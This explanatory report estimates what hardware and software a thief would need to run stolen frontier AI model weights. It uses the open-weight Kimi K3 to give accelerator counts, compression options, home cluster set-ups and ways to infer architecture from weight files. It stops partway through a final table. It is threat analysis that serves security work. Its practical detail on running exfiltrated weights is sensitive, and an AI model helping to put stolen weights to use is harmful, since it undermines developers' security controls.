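# Hardware requirements as a limit on who can use stolen AI model weights

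## Why does a leaked AI model need special hardware when a leaked DVD key does not?

Anyone who copies a large AI model's file has the complete model, but running it takes a set of costly specialised chips that few people own. Most digital secrets that leaked earlier needed no such hardware. The need for these chips may limit how many people and organisations could use a stolen model.

People could break the encryption on film discs with a home computer. DeCSS, a small program that appeared in 1999, removed the encryption from DVDs. According to a US appeals court opinion, *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (Newman, 2001), a user put a DVD in the drive, clicked an icon on a Windows computer and got an unprotected copy of the film on the hard drive. The AACS key, which became public in 2007 and unlocked the later HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, was a 16-byte number, short enough for one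 line of a forum post. It also worked on a home computer, with free software and a suitable disc drive.

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a model called Kimi K3 for anyone to download. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the download at 1.56 terabytes, about 98 billion times the size of the AACS key. Size alone is a minor obstacle, because a file that large fits on one consumer hard drive and a home connection of one gigabit per second could download it in about three and a half hours. But running a large model takes far more computation than decrypting a disc. A cheap disc player can decrypt a disc, and shops were already selling the necessary hardware to the public by 1999, whereas the machines that can run a large model are mostly in data centres.

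### What running a model involves

The file holds the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. K3 has 2.8 trillion of these numbers, called parameters. Hyperstack calculates that they take up roughly 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, before any overhead.

Weights produce output only when a computer runs the model, a process called inference, which proceeds one token at a time. A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes. Four tokens make about three words, according to a report on protecting model weights by the research organisation RAND (2024). The computer splits the user's text into tokens, turns each into a list of numbers, and combines those numbers with the weights by multiplication and addition, layer after layer. K3 has 93 layers. The result is a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, which contains about 160,000 tokens in K3's case.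 The software uses these scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. A 750-word answer takes about a thousand rounds.

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. Moonshot AI's model card gives 104 billion active parameters per token, under 4% of the total. This design greatly reduces calculation but not storage, because the selection changes from token to token and any parameter may be needed next. The chips must still read about 50 gigabytes of active parameters to produce each token.

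Ordinary processors do this slowly. Accelerators, such as Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs, are chips built for AI calculations, with very fast memory attached. Inference runs at full speed only if all the weights are in that memory. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes, about a fiftieth of what K3's weights take up. Operators therefore split the model across several accelerators, usually eight to a server, connected by links fast enough for the chips to work on each token together.

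Training takes much more computing power than inference because the developer has to run the model over trillions of tokens and keep correcting its parameters. RAND estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took thousands of GPU-years to train (a GPU-year is one GPU running for a year), at a reported cost of $78 million. Sixteen of the same GPUs would need more than sixty years to supply one thousand GPU-years. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so the money spent on training would have paid for over 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief avoids the cost of training and needs only the hardware for inference, which is a tiny fraction of a training cluster but still many times what a home computer has.

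### Friction

In a passage that Newman quotes, Lewis Kaplan, the trial judge in the DeCSS case, recalled that someone who wanted to sell pirated copies of a book once "needed a printing press", and that the copyright holder could usually trace the copies back to their source. With DeCSS, every recipient could decrypt films and also pass the program on. Stolen weights can spread from one recipient to the next as DeCSS did, but using them, like printing pirated books, takes substantial equipment that somebody has to own, power and pay for.

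A hardware requirement is a form of friction, meaning that it stops some users and slows others without making use impossible. Good encryption is stronger than friction, since a person without the key gets nothing, however patient or rich. The effect of friction also depends on the user. A student with a laptop would give up, and a university department might succeed after weeks of looking for accelerators and someone to set them up, while a cloud company with idle servers would hardly notice.

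People disagree about how much the need for special hardware limits the use of stolen models. Some argue that the chips are so expensive and scarce that only a few organisations could ever run a stolen frontier model. Others argue that hardware only delays people, because a determined user can rent the chips, wait for prices to fall or use a copy that someone else is already running.

RAND leaned towards the second view in 2024. Its report called the abuse of stolen weights "eminently feasible" and named just two prerequisites, computing power for inference and the architecture (the design that determines how the parameters fit together). RAND's low price for inference, half a cent per thousand tokens, makes sense as an average over hardware that stays busy, but it may understate the cost to a thief working alone. The thief has to get a whole set of accelerators before producing any tokens,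 and the set costs the same per hour however many tokens it produces.

### Minimum hardware, speed and number of copies

Whether someone "can run" a model depends on what they want from it. They may want a single copy at any speed, which sets the minimum hardware, or they may want a faster copy or many copies.

To run a model, the hardware needs enough memory to hold all the weights, plus some for the text being processed. K3 can "barely fit" on a server with eight Nvidia B300 accelerators, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the release notes for vLLM, a free program for running models. Recommendations tend to be higher than the minimum and are easily mistaken for it. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more accelerators for efficiency, though the model can run on fewer.

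Speed varies widely even with the same number of chips. On 16 of Nvidia's recent GB300 accelerators, vLLM measured 118 tokens a second for a single user. Adding a small helper model, which drafts several tokens ahead for K3 to check in one pass, raised this to 370. A user of Moonshot AI's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, ran the same file on 16 older H200 accelerators and got 16.8 tokens a second. The older chips cannot calculate directly in K3's compact number format, so the software has to convert the weights as it runs. A long programming task of 100,000 tokens would take four and a half minutes on the GB300s with the helper, 14 minutes without it, and about an hour and 40 minutes on the H200s. The H200s' speed would be tolerable for someone with one question, but probably not for an attacker racing a security team.

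The number of copies matters to anyone who wants a lot of work done at once, but one copy can serve several users. Operators do this by batching, or processing many requests together on the same hardware. When the H200 user sent 54 requests at the same time, total output rose to about 147 tokens a second, nearly nine times the single-user figure, and the median wait for an answer rose from 28 seconds to 60. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) treats this as the basic trade-off in serving a model, in which each user receives tokens more slowly as more people share an accelerator. Operators face a similar choice when dividing the model among chips. vLLM describes one arrangement that gives fast answers but low total output, and another that raises total output but slows each user's answers.

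Past a certain load, the operator needs to run a second copy of the model on a second set of accelerators. A person who wants a few answers needs only one slow copy, but a government that wants thousands of AI agents working in parallel needs many fast ones, so the minimum hardware for running one copy is nearly irrelevant to it.

### Open-weight models as stand-ins

The companies behind the leading closed models do not publish those models' hardware requirements, so most of the usable evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These are a fair comparison for a stolen model of the same size because an accelerator runs stolen weights the same way it runs licensed ones. The memory required depends on the number of parameters and the bits used for each, while speed depends largely on the number of active parameters and the chips used.

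K3 is also close to the frontier in ability. Moonshot AI ranked it behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models at the time, and ahead of the other models it tested. This ranking is not evidence that the closed models are the same size as K3, and a larger model would need more hardware. Hardware needs also depend on how many bits are used to store each parameter. Moonshot trained K3 to work with four-bit weights. A stolen model with the same number of parameters, stored at 16 bits each, would take up 5.6 terabytes. Quantization could shrink it by storing each parameter in fewer bits, usually at some risk to quality.

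In other ways K3 is easier to run than a stolen model would be. Anyone who downloads it also gets documentation, including a Moonshot AI model card that lists the number and type of layers, the number of experts and much else about the architecture. A thief may get only the weights. RAND considered the lack of architectural information a modest obstacle, because many more employees know a model's architecture than can read its weights, and an outsider might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

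Missing software looks like the larger problem. K3's design breaks most of the assumptions in existing programs for running models, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). LMSYS worked with Moonshot and Nvidia to have its program, SGLang, ready on release day. Five days before the release, the vLLM project reported that Moonshot had contributed code for one of the hardest parts and that selected partners were already testing the result (vLLM, 2026).

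Even with all this, the H200 user had trouble with the version of vLLM made for K3. A fault put about 130 gigabytes of weights on each accelerator, whether there were 16 or 32, and left too little room for anything else. The user switched to SGLang, which worked after two small repairs. Both programs are free and had been adapted to K3 with its developer's help. Someone with stolen weights would have no adapted software unless the thief had also taken the developer's own. Coding models may make it easier to write the missing software. Moonshot says that an early version of K3 did most of its team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level routines that run on accelerators, and a thief could use a legally available model for similar tasks.

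Legal hosts also complicate the comparison, because they run a model on their own or rented hardware and let others use it over the internet. Moonshot sells access to K3 at $15 per million tokens of output, and NVIDIA (2026) offers a trial service. Umans, a smaller host, says in *Kimi K3 from day zero* that it served the model from the first day without any partnership with the developer, and argues that it needed only open weights to do this. The case supports the view that hardware requirements only delay use of a model, at least for firms that already know how to run servers, though Umans says the smallest setup that works is one B300 server or two servers with the older B200 chips.

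Many hosts offer K3, so hardly anyone who wants to use it has to run it themselves. The number of people who do run it is therefore a poor estimate of how many could if they had no alternative. No legitimate company could openly sell access to a stolen model, so people who wanted to use one would have to find the hardware themselves or find a host willing to break the law.

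## How many accelerators does one copy of a frontier model need?

One copy of Kimi K3 needs eight accelerators with 288 gigabytes of memory each, or 16 to 32 smaller ones. The developers of the leading closed models keep the sizes secret, but outside estimates imply that a copy would need one to seven servers fitted with the larger accelerators.

The accelerators' combined memory has to hold the weights, the working data for every text in progress and some extra space for the software.

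### Weights

The size of the weights depends on two numbers:

weights in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

One trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, 1 terabyte at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits.

K3's file is about 160 gigabytes larger than four bits per parameter would imply, as the cloud company Spheron notes in its guide to running the model. Around half of the difference comes from MXFP4, the format K3 uses for most of its parameters, in which every group of 32 four-bit numbers shares an eight-bit scaling factor. This adds a quarter of a bit to each parameter, and 2.8 trillion parameters at 4.25 bits each come to 1.49 terabytes. The rest comes from parts that Moonshot AI kept at higher precision. According to SGLang's developers, these include the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, and the routers, which choose the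 experts.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many interchangeable blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. K3 has 896 experts in each of 92 layers, or 82,432 in total, with about 33 million parameters each. At 4.25 bits per parameter, they should take up 1,446 gigabytes. A breakdown of the file by the chipmaker AMD (2026) gives the same figure. The rest of the model has only 2% of the parameters but takes up 114 gigabytes, or 7% of the file, because Moonshot stored it at 16 bits per parameter.

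### Text in progress

A model chooses each token based on the earlier ones. Repeating the calculations for those every time would be slow, so the software keeps the intermediate results in a "key-value cache" in accelerator memory. The cache grows with every token, including those in the user's input, and each user adds another cache.

SGLang's developers say K3's cache takes up about 27 kilobytes per token on each accelerator. A text of a million tokens, roughly the longest that K3 accepts, therefore needs about 29 gigabytes on each. AMD stores the cached numbers at 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory needed.

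These figures are low for such a large model. Only 24 of K3's 93 layers keep a cache that grows with the text, while the other 69 condense the text into a fixed-size summary, about 54 megabytes per request on each accelerator. A conventional design with the same dimensions would store 48 kilobytes per token in every layer, more than 40 times as much as one of K3's caching layers. At that rate, a text of a million tokens would need about 4.8 terabytes, three times the size of the weights.

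Someone who stole a model with a conventional design could avoid most of this memory use by keeping texts short. A text of ten thousand tokens, about 7,500 words, would need a cache of around 46 gigabytes. The cache matters much more to a host with many users, or to anyone running agents on long programming tasks.

The software also needs room for buffers, temporary results and the gaps that form as it assigns and frees memory. AMD lists these uses of memory but leaves them out of its total because they vary between setups.

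### Fitting Kimi K3 onto real chips

Nvidia's B200 accelerator has 192 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,536 gigabytes. By Spheron's calculation, K3's file is about 25 gigabytes too large for that server. Trimming the excess, which is less than 2% of the file, would still leave no memory for any text. The weights also take up more space on the chips than on disk, because every chip keeps its own copy of some small parts. An even split across eight chips would put 195 gigabytes on each, but AMD's layout puts 205 gigabytes on each. vLLM lists a minimum of 16 B200s, which is two full servers with 3,072 gigabytes in total.

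Nvidia's B300 and AMD's MI355X each have 288 gigabytes of memory. Eight of either chip have 2,304 gigabytes, which leaves about 743 gigabytes after the weights. AMD added 15.5 gigabytes per chip for one text of a million tokens and found that the weights and the text together fill 71% of an MI355X. It then had K3 answer 1,319 school maths problems on eight of these chips. The test limited texts to about 16,000 tokens and AMD published no speeds, so it confirms that the model fits and works but not how well it performs. vLLM's recipe for K3 also sets a minimum of eight chips, either MI355Xs or Nvidia's GB300s. Dell's copy of the model card lists only one compatible Dell server, which uses B300s.

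SGLang's documentation gives the number of chips per copy for a wider range of hardware.

| Accelerator | Memory per chip | Chips for one copy of K3 | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8 | 2.3 TB |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 8 | 2.3 TB |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 16 | 3.1 TB |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 2.3 TB |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 32 | 2.6 TB |

In practice, an operator needs roughly one and a half to two times as much memory as the weights file takes up. This is partly because servers usually hold eight chips, so total memory rises in large steps.

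Official minimums are not hard limits. vLLM's recipe did not include the H100, a chip from 2022, but Hyperstack had K3 running on 32 H100s the day after the model's release, with the full million-token limit. Compression can lower the requirement further. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* is a version of K3 for a single server with eight H200s, half the usual number. It stores the experts at 2.5 bits per parameter, which by the formula reduces their size from 1,446 gigabytes to about 850. Compression this strong usually makes a model's answers worse.

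### Why every expert has to be in memory

K3 uses only 16 of the 896 experts in a layer for each token, plus two shared experts that process every token, but processing even a short text uses nearly all of them. If the model's choices of experts were spread evenly, a single user's text would use about 99% of a layer's experts within 256 tokens, or about 190 words. An operator could fetch experts from cheaper memory as needed, but the model would run much more slowly.

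### Why the chips need fast links

Operators who want quick answers usually split every layer across all the chips. Each chip multiplies its share of the weights, and the chips must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. In a simple version of this method described by vLLM, the chips make two exchanges per layer, or 186 per token for K3. At 100 tokens a second, they would have about 54 microseconds for each exchange and the calculation before it. The links inside a server, or inside a rack built to work as one machine, are fast enough for this, but ordinary network connections between separate computers generally are not.

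With slower links, an operator can instead give each chip a set of consecutive whole layers and have it pass its results to the next chip. The chips then exchange far less data, but a single request uses only one chip at a time while the others sit idle.

SGLang's developers compared the two approaches on 16 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, measuring how fast K3 read users' input. With 32 requests in progress, the assembly line processed 4,550 tokens a second per chip, against 1,652 when every chip worked on every layer. With fewer than about eight requests, the assembly line processed only 1,227, while an arrangement that divides the work within layers reached 1,947. So although the assembly line tolerates slow links, it is a poor choice for a thief working alone, who would have few requests to run at once.

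### Why Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more

One server with eight B300s is enough for a small organisation. SGLang's documentation reports a limit of 101 simultaneous requests on such a server, or 68 with a helper model, in a test with requests of about 9,000 tokens. The limit comes from memory, because each request reserves some for K3's fixed-size summaries. It falls sharply for very long texts, and the eight chips in AMD's layout have room for fewer than ten texts of a million tokens each at once.

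Moonshot AI's reason for the higher number is that a model runs more efficiently when fast links connect more chips. Sixty-four B300s have 18.4 terabytes of memory, and one copy of K3's weights takes up less than a tenth of it. The rest can hold caches for many more users, although operators usually give up some of this space to duplicate parts of the model. Each expert also receives tokens from more users at once, so a chip can apply an expert's weights to more tokens each time it reads them from memory. A test cited in SGLang's documentation reached about 3,000 tokens a second per chip on 64 chips.

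NVIDIA's documentation describes intermediate-sized set-ups of 16 to 32 GB200s or 16 to 24 GB300s. In the larger ones, one group of chips processes users' input and another generates the answers, and each group holds its own copy of the weights. vLLM's recipe also recommends several servers for "real production traffic". These recommendations are for companies that sell access to a model and want a low cost per token.

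### How large are the closed models?

Outsiders have tried to infer the size of closed models from their speed and price. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, noted that OpenAI served GPT-4o about twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, at a third of the price. Using a model of accelerator running costs, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two, compared with 1.8 trillion for the original GPT-4. Erdil guessed that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 400 billion. At those sizes and 8 bits per parameter, either of the newer models would fit on one server with eight H100s, whereas GPT-4 would need several servers.

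Erdil thought companies shifted to smaller models trained on more data mainly because demand grew after GPT-4 came out, which made the cost of running a model matter more. The shift also made the models easier for a thief to run. Erdil did not expect the trend to last, and gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4.

A more recent method relies on what a model knows. A model can work out some answers by reasoning, but it has to store an isolated fact, such as the founding year of a minor university, somewhere in its parameters. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and put them to 201 models. Among 93 open-weight models of known size, the results followed a simple rule:

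share of correct answers = 0.159 × log₁₀(number of parameters) + a constant

Every tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to a model's score. Li used this relationship to estimate the size of closed models from their scores. The method is useful for estimating hardware needs because scores depended more on a model's total parameters than on its active ones, and the total also determines how much memory the model needs.

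The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, with a margin of error of about a factor of three in either direction. Benjamin and Lawrence, writing on the forum LessWrong, repeated the analysis and got 1.5 trillion. They found two main faults. The first was in the scoring, which subtracted a point for each wrong answer. The code raised any negative total for a level to zero, although the paper said it did not. This raised the scores of small models, which guess a lot, far more than those of large ones. Because the gap in scores was smaller, each extra point at the top of the scale implied a bigger increase in size. The second fault was that 131 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, such as questions about researchers who share a name. Benjamin and Lawrence removed them.

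Benjamin and Lawrence did not present 1.5 trillion as a reliable figure. Their corrections widened the margin of error from a factor of 3 to a factor of 5.7, and they took the large change as a sign that the method is fragile. They did confirm that knowledge of obscure facts grows with the number of parameters.

Li has since revised the paper, removing 89 ambiguous questions and the penalty for wrong answers. The new estimates are 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 (90% interval: 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and 3.5 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (1.1 to 11.2 trillion).

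The revised figures are still rough. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered 80.5%, and this two-point difference is enough to make GPT-5.5 look a third larger. Only two of the open models that Li used to fit the rule have more than about a trillion parameters, so the estimates for the largest closed models extrapolate well beyond most of the data. Refusals also distort the results. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 1.6 trillion parameters, but the estimate for its successor, Opus 4.8, is 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to Opus 4.8 declining to answer more often, and treats the estimates for such cautious models as lower bounds.

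The three figures for GPT-5.5 all come from versions of the same set of questions, and differ mainly because the researchers scored the answers differently. A range of 1.5 to 10 trillion parameters seems a fair summary of what outsiders know about the size of the leading closed models of mid-2026.

### Accelerators for a stolen closed model

The table below converts this range into numbers of accelerators, assuming that the operator uses whole servers of eight chips and that the weights fill at most 70% of the memory, close to the 68% that K3's weights fill on eight B300s. These assumptions reproduce the published accelerator counts for K3 on all three types of chip.

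| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size of weights | 288 GB chips | 192 GB chips | 80 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 trillion | 4 | 0.75 TB | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 1.5 trillion | 8 | 1.5 TB | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 5 trillion | 4 | 2.5 TB | 16 | 24 | 48 |
| 5 trillion | 8 | 5 TB | 32 | 40 | 96 |
| 10 trillion | 4 | 5 TB | 32 | 40 | 96 |
| 10 trillion | 8 | 10 TB | 56 | 80 | 184 |

With the largest chips, the requirement grows from one server in the smallest case to seven in the largest, and with H100s it grows from two to 23. Under Li's central estimate, Claude Fable 5 would need 16 of the largest chips at 4 bits or 24 at 8 bits, two or three times as many as K3 needs.

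The number of bits per parameter matters as much as the number of parameters, and outsiders do not know which formats the closed developers use. A thief who obtained an 8-bit file could convert it to 4 bits and run it on as few as half as many chips. The converted model might perform worse than K3 does at 4 bits, unless its developer had trained it for that format, as Moonshot did with K3.

An unreleased model could be larger than any in the table, since a company that uses a model only internally has less reason to keep it cheap to run. Erdil thought that 2024 hardware could already serve a 100-trillion-parameter model at 10 to 20 tokens a second, for about $3,000 per million tokens. Even at 4 bits per parameter, such a model would need about 250 chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each.

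### What the file reveals about the architecture

A thief with enough accelerators still needs a program that applies the weights in the right order. The thief can learn part of the model's design from the weight file. K3's weights consist of 497,220 blocks of numbers, called tensors, and the file's headers list each tensor's name, dimensions and number format. AMD used these headers to calculate how much memory K3 would need on its chips. Anyone with a similar file could find the number of layers, the number and size of the experts, and the bits per parameter, and use them to calculate how many accelerators the model needs.

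Such a list leaves out other details. The dimensions of K3's tensors do not show that the model picks 16 experts per token, or that its activation function, a formula applied to intermediate results between multiplications, is an unusual one called SiTU-GLU. They also do not show fixed constants, such as the limit on how fast K3's attention layers let old information fade. Developers usually keep these settings in a small separate file or in the program code. They also store the vocabulary separately, and without it the model's output is a series of numbers rather than text.

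*How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a discussion on LessWrong, is about a thief who has only the weights. One participant thought the thief could quickly find a standard activation function by trying each one and testing the results. Another guessed that rebuilding the whole model could take anywhere from many months of one person's work to millions of years, depending on how many new ideas the model contained. For comparison, they cited Google's open-weight model Gemma, which outside programmers struggled to get working even with a published description and a faulty version of the code.

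These are informal guesses, and the second covers too wide a range to be very useful as an estimate, but it does show that the difficulty depends mainly on how many of the model's components are new. A model built from published components would be fairly easy to reconstruct, while one like K3, with several new components, would be very hard without documentation. The participants also considered the situation unlikely, because a thief who could reach the weights could probably take at least part of the code. RAND's view that a missing architecture is only a modest obstacle is plausible for a thief with inside access, but less so for someone who later receives only the weights.

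### Software

Getting a model to run correctly can be hard, even with the developer's help. According to vLLM's recipe, a mismatch between two settings on AMD chips can corrupt K3's output without an error message. In mid-September 2026, seven weeks after the release, SGLang's documentation still described only two of its many K3 configurations as verified on the final weights, both for servers with B300s.

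Making the model fast takes further work. vLLM's programmers rewrote a routine that prepares data for K3's attention layers, cutting its running time from 870 microseconds to 34 and making the model about 6% quicker to respond when used with a helper model. A new routine for small multiplications saved about 10%. A thief could do without improvements of this size, since skipping any one of them would slow the model only a little.

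Outside programmers also help improve the software that runs public models. After Moonshot published its code for K3's attention layers, an independent programmer sped it up for the H100, and the vLLM team tested the changes and added them to its own program within a day. Someone with stolen weights could use any public code that suited the model, but could hardly ask outsiders to fix the remaining code.

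### Other makers' chips

Some developers serve their models on chips other than Nvidia's. Google, for example, runs Gemini on its own TPUs. Code written for a TPU does not run on an Nvidia GPU, so a thief who took both the weights and the code might still be unable to use them on the most widely available hardware. The weights can move between chips because they are only numbers, but someone has to rewrite the low-level routines and may also have to convert the weights to a format the new chip can process.

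Specialists quickly adapted K3 to different chips. The model ran on Nvidia and AMD chips on release day, and SGLang's documentation now includes Huawei's Ascend chips, at 32 cards per copy. NVIDIA (2026) released a version in its own four-bit format on 14 August, 18 days after Moonshot published the weights. A thief without documentation or the developer's help would probably need longer, unless the stolen model closely resembled one that already ran on the thief's chips.

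A thief could avoid the conversion by using the original type of chip, which for Gemini is Google's TPU. Google rents out TPUs, but the thief would mostly have to run the stolen weights in Google's own data centres.

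## Can cheaper, slower machines run the same model?

The accelerator counts above are minimums for fast use. A computer can also keep a model's weights in ordinary memory or on disk and read them more slowly. Hobbyists have run Kimi K3 on a laptop, at one token every three seconds, and on clusters of desktop computers costing $60,000 to $100,000, at about 15 tokens a second.

### The speed limit

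To produce a token, a machine has to read all of the model's active parameters. Its memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second, therefore limits the speed for a single user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

In the forum thread *Nvidia releases Kimi K2.5 NVFP4! (1T, 591GB)*, a user applied this rule to an earlier Kimi model with 32 billion active parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes at four bits each. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, reads 273 gigabytes a second, so it could generate at most about 17 tokens a second. The model is too large for one Spark, and linking several raises the limit only if they all work on each token at the same time, because machines that take turns read no faster than one.

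Going by AMD's breakdown, a machine running the released K3 file has to read about 137 gigabytes per token. This consists of about 26 gigabytes of experts (16 of every 896) and all of the other 114 gigabytes except the image-processing parts and most of the vocabulary table. Moonshot stored those 114 gigabytes mostly at 16 bits per parameter. An operator who compressed everything to 4.25 bits per parameter could bring the total down to 55 gigabytes for K3's 104 billion active parameters.

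| Where the weights are | Bandwidth | Limit at 55 GB per token | Limit at 137 GB per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fast laptop's solid-state disk | 12.8 GB/s | 0.2 tokens/s | 0.1 tokens/s |
| Server with 16 channels of DDR4 memory | 410 GB/s | 7 | 3 |
| Server with newer DDR5 memory | 576 GB/s | 10 | 4 |
| 16 linked DGX Sparks | 4.4 TB/s | 79 | 32 |
| 8 accelerators with 8 TB/s each | 64 TB/s | 1,160 | 470 |

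### Why measured speeds are lower

vLLM measured 118 tokens a second on 16 GB300s, about an eighth of what the chips' bandwidth would allow. Duplicated weights probably explain part of the gap. In AMD's layout for eight chips, duplication makes each chip read about 27 gigabytes per token instead of 17, which alone lowers the limit from 470 tokens a second to about 295. The chips also wait for each other's results in every layer, and each of the many small calculations takes time to start.

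Ordinary processors are also slow at the calculations themselves. *KTransformers*, a paper about running the experts from ordinary memory and the rest of the model on a graphics card, identifies the processor's limited computing power and the time it spends coordinating with the card as the main obstacles. Every kind of machine slows down on long texts because it has to reread the cache of earlier text for each new token.

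A helper model can recover some of the speed by drafting tokens for K3 to check. Memory bandwidth limits the number of passes through K3 per second, but one pass can yield several tokens if K3 accepts the drafts. vLLM's helper averaged about 4.7 accepted tokens per pass on coding and 2.6 on creative writing. The gain should be smaller on a machine with slow memory, because the drafted tokens use different experts and each pass reads more of them.

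### Running from disk

A mixture-of-experts model is well suited to running from disk because each token uses only a small part of the file. The software keeps in memory the parts that every token uses and fetches the experts chosen for each token from disk. Willison (2026) described hobbyists using this method to run Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, on a MacBook Pro with 96 gigabytes of memory. Another hobbyist ran a model with 397 billion parameters on an iPhone, at 0.6 tokens a second.

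WASTE, a program for running models this way, can run K3 on a MacBook Pro with 64 gigabytes of memory, its developers announced on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. They compressed the experts to about three bits per parameter, so each token requires reading 17 gigabytes from the disk. At 12.8 gigabytes a second, that takes 1.3 seconds, which limits the speed to 0.75 tokens a second. The laptop's actual speed was 0.32 to 0.34 tokens a second. Disk reading took just over half the time and calculation took most of the rest, which limits how much a faster disk would help. One commenter estimated that even a bank of disks reading 100 gigabytes a second would raise the speed to only 0.6 tokens a second.

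OakMind AI's *Kimi K3 NVFP4* is a version of K3 for a single DGX Spark. It also reads the experts from disk but keeps them at four bits, and it produced 0.16 tokens a second. In the longest test, it reached the 256-token limit while still reasoning and gave no answer. Writing that many tokens would take about 26 minutes at that speed.

A workstation with far more memory did little better. Daily News' *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp* reports that it averaged 0.23 tokens a second with 512 gigabytes of DDR5 and two RTX 6000 graphics cards. It was so slow that it was probably also reading part of the model from disk.

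### Running from ordinary memory

A machine with enough ordinary memory to hold the whole model doesn't have to keep reading it from disk. In February 2025, KTransformers' *GPT-4/o1-level Local VSCode Copilot on a Desktop with only 24GB VRAM* showed this with DeepSeek-R1, a leading open-weight model of the time with 671 billion parameters. The setup used 382 gigabytes of ordinary memory and 14 gigabytes on a graphics card. In May 2026, a Reddit user reported about 4 tokens a second from Kimi K2.5 on a desktop with an RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card, and 768 gigabytes of Optane, a discontinued type of Intel memory that is slower than standard memory. K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2.5, so it would run at most about a third as fast on that machine.

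Many home builders compress Moonshot AI's K3 to make it fit. Unsloth's guide to the model lists versions of 861 and 594 gigabytes, down from 1.56 terabytes. The larger version picks the same most likely next token as the original about 90% of the time, and the smaller one 79%. Unsloth, which makes these versions, calls the smaller one "surprisingly usable". Featherless, which sells access to K3 and so has an interest in discouraging home use, considers nothing smaller than the 861-gigabyte version worth running. Small differences per token can add up over a long task, so the 79% version seems a poor substitute for the original in programming, though it may be good enough for short questions.

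A home machine with 768 gigabytes of DDR5 memory and two RTX 5090 gaming cards ran a two-bit version of K3 at about 4 tokens a second, according to Daily News' *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second*. The figure comes from one user's post, and the standard benchmark program crashed on the machine.

Old servers may be a cheaper way to get enough memory. A post on Hugging Face proposed running K3 on a used two-processor server with 1.5 terabytes of DDR4 and two old graphics cards, for $6,230 to $9,150. It predicted 3 to 6 tokens a second, but its author had not built the machine. The plan puts everything except the experts on the cards, which have 64 gigabytes between them. Those parts take up 114 gigabytes at K3's original precision, so they would need compressing too. The prediction also looks optimistic because the DDR5 machine produced only 4 tokens a second with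 faster memory and a smaller version of the model.

Readers of the post disputed the price. One put 128 gigabytes of second-hand DDR4 at about $1,800, which would make 1.5 terabytes cost over $21,000, compared with $4,080 to $6,000 in the plan. Another was assembling two old servers with a total of 512 gigabytes for about $5,000, and got about 15 tokens a second from a two-bit version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much smaller model. Even the 594-gigabyte version of K3 would not fit in 512 gigabytes. Memory prices have also been rising, which raises the cost of this approach more than most.

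### Linked desktop computers

The fastest home set-ups use several desktop computers with unusually fast memory. Apple's Mac Studio came with up to 512 gigabytes of memory, enough for a compressed version of the previous Kimi generation. oMLX, a site that collects benchmarks, lists Kimi K2.6 at 21 tokens a second on one such Mac. Kimi K3 needed four Macs linked together. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* reports that Alex Ziskind, who tests AI hardware, got 14.7 tokens a second from an 817-gigabyte version on this set-up. The Macs cost about $16,000 each, and Apple has since discontinued them.

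A member of Nvidia's developer forum, ciprianveg, ran the uncompressed K3 at home on 16 DGX Sparks, eight of their own and eight of their brother's. The first results in *Full Kimi K3 running on 16x GB10 cluster* showed over 21 tokens a second, but this was inflated because K3 was repeating itself, and repeated text is easy for the helper model to predict. Once this was fixed, the cluster ran at about 15 tokens a second. The 16 H200s described earlier were only slightly faster for a single user, although they could serve dozens of requests at once.

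Another user on Hugging Face put the cost of 16 Sparks with networking at about $100,000, and of enough used data-centre GPUs at $350,000 or more. One forum member estimated that the Sparks together draw little more than 2,000 watts, about as much as an electric kettle. So a wealthy individual or a small company could run a model like K3 privately, without a data centre or a cloud account.

Each cluster has about 2 terabytes of memory. A closed model with 5 trillion parameters would need 2.5 terabytes at four bits per parameter, so it would not fit without further compression or more machines. The software would also need changes. WASTE, for example, supports only the types of attention layer that Kimi models use, and its developers say a model with a more ordinary design would need new code.

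### How much a slow machine can do in a day

This table covers the K3 set-ups whose builders published both writing and reading speeds. Writing speed is how fast the machine produces new tokens, and reading speed is how fast it processes the user's input. The last column assumes that the machine writes all day at the speed shown.

| Machine | Version of K3 | Writing speed (tokens/s) | Reading speed (tokens/s) | Tokens written per day |
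|---|---|---|---|---|
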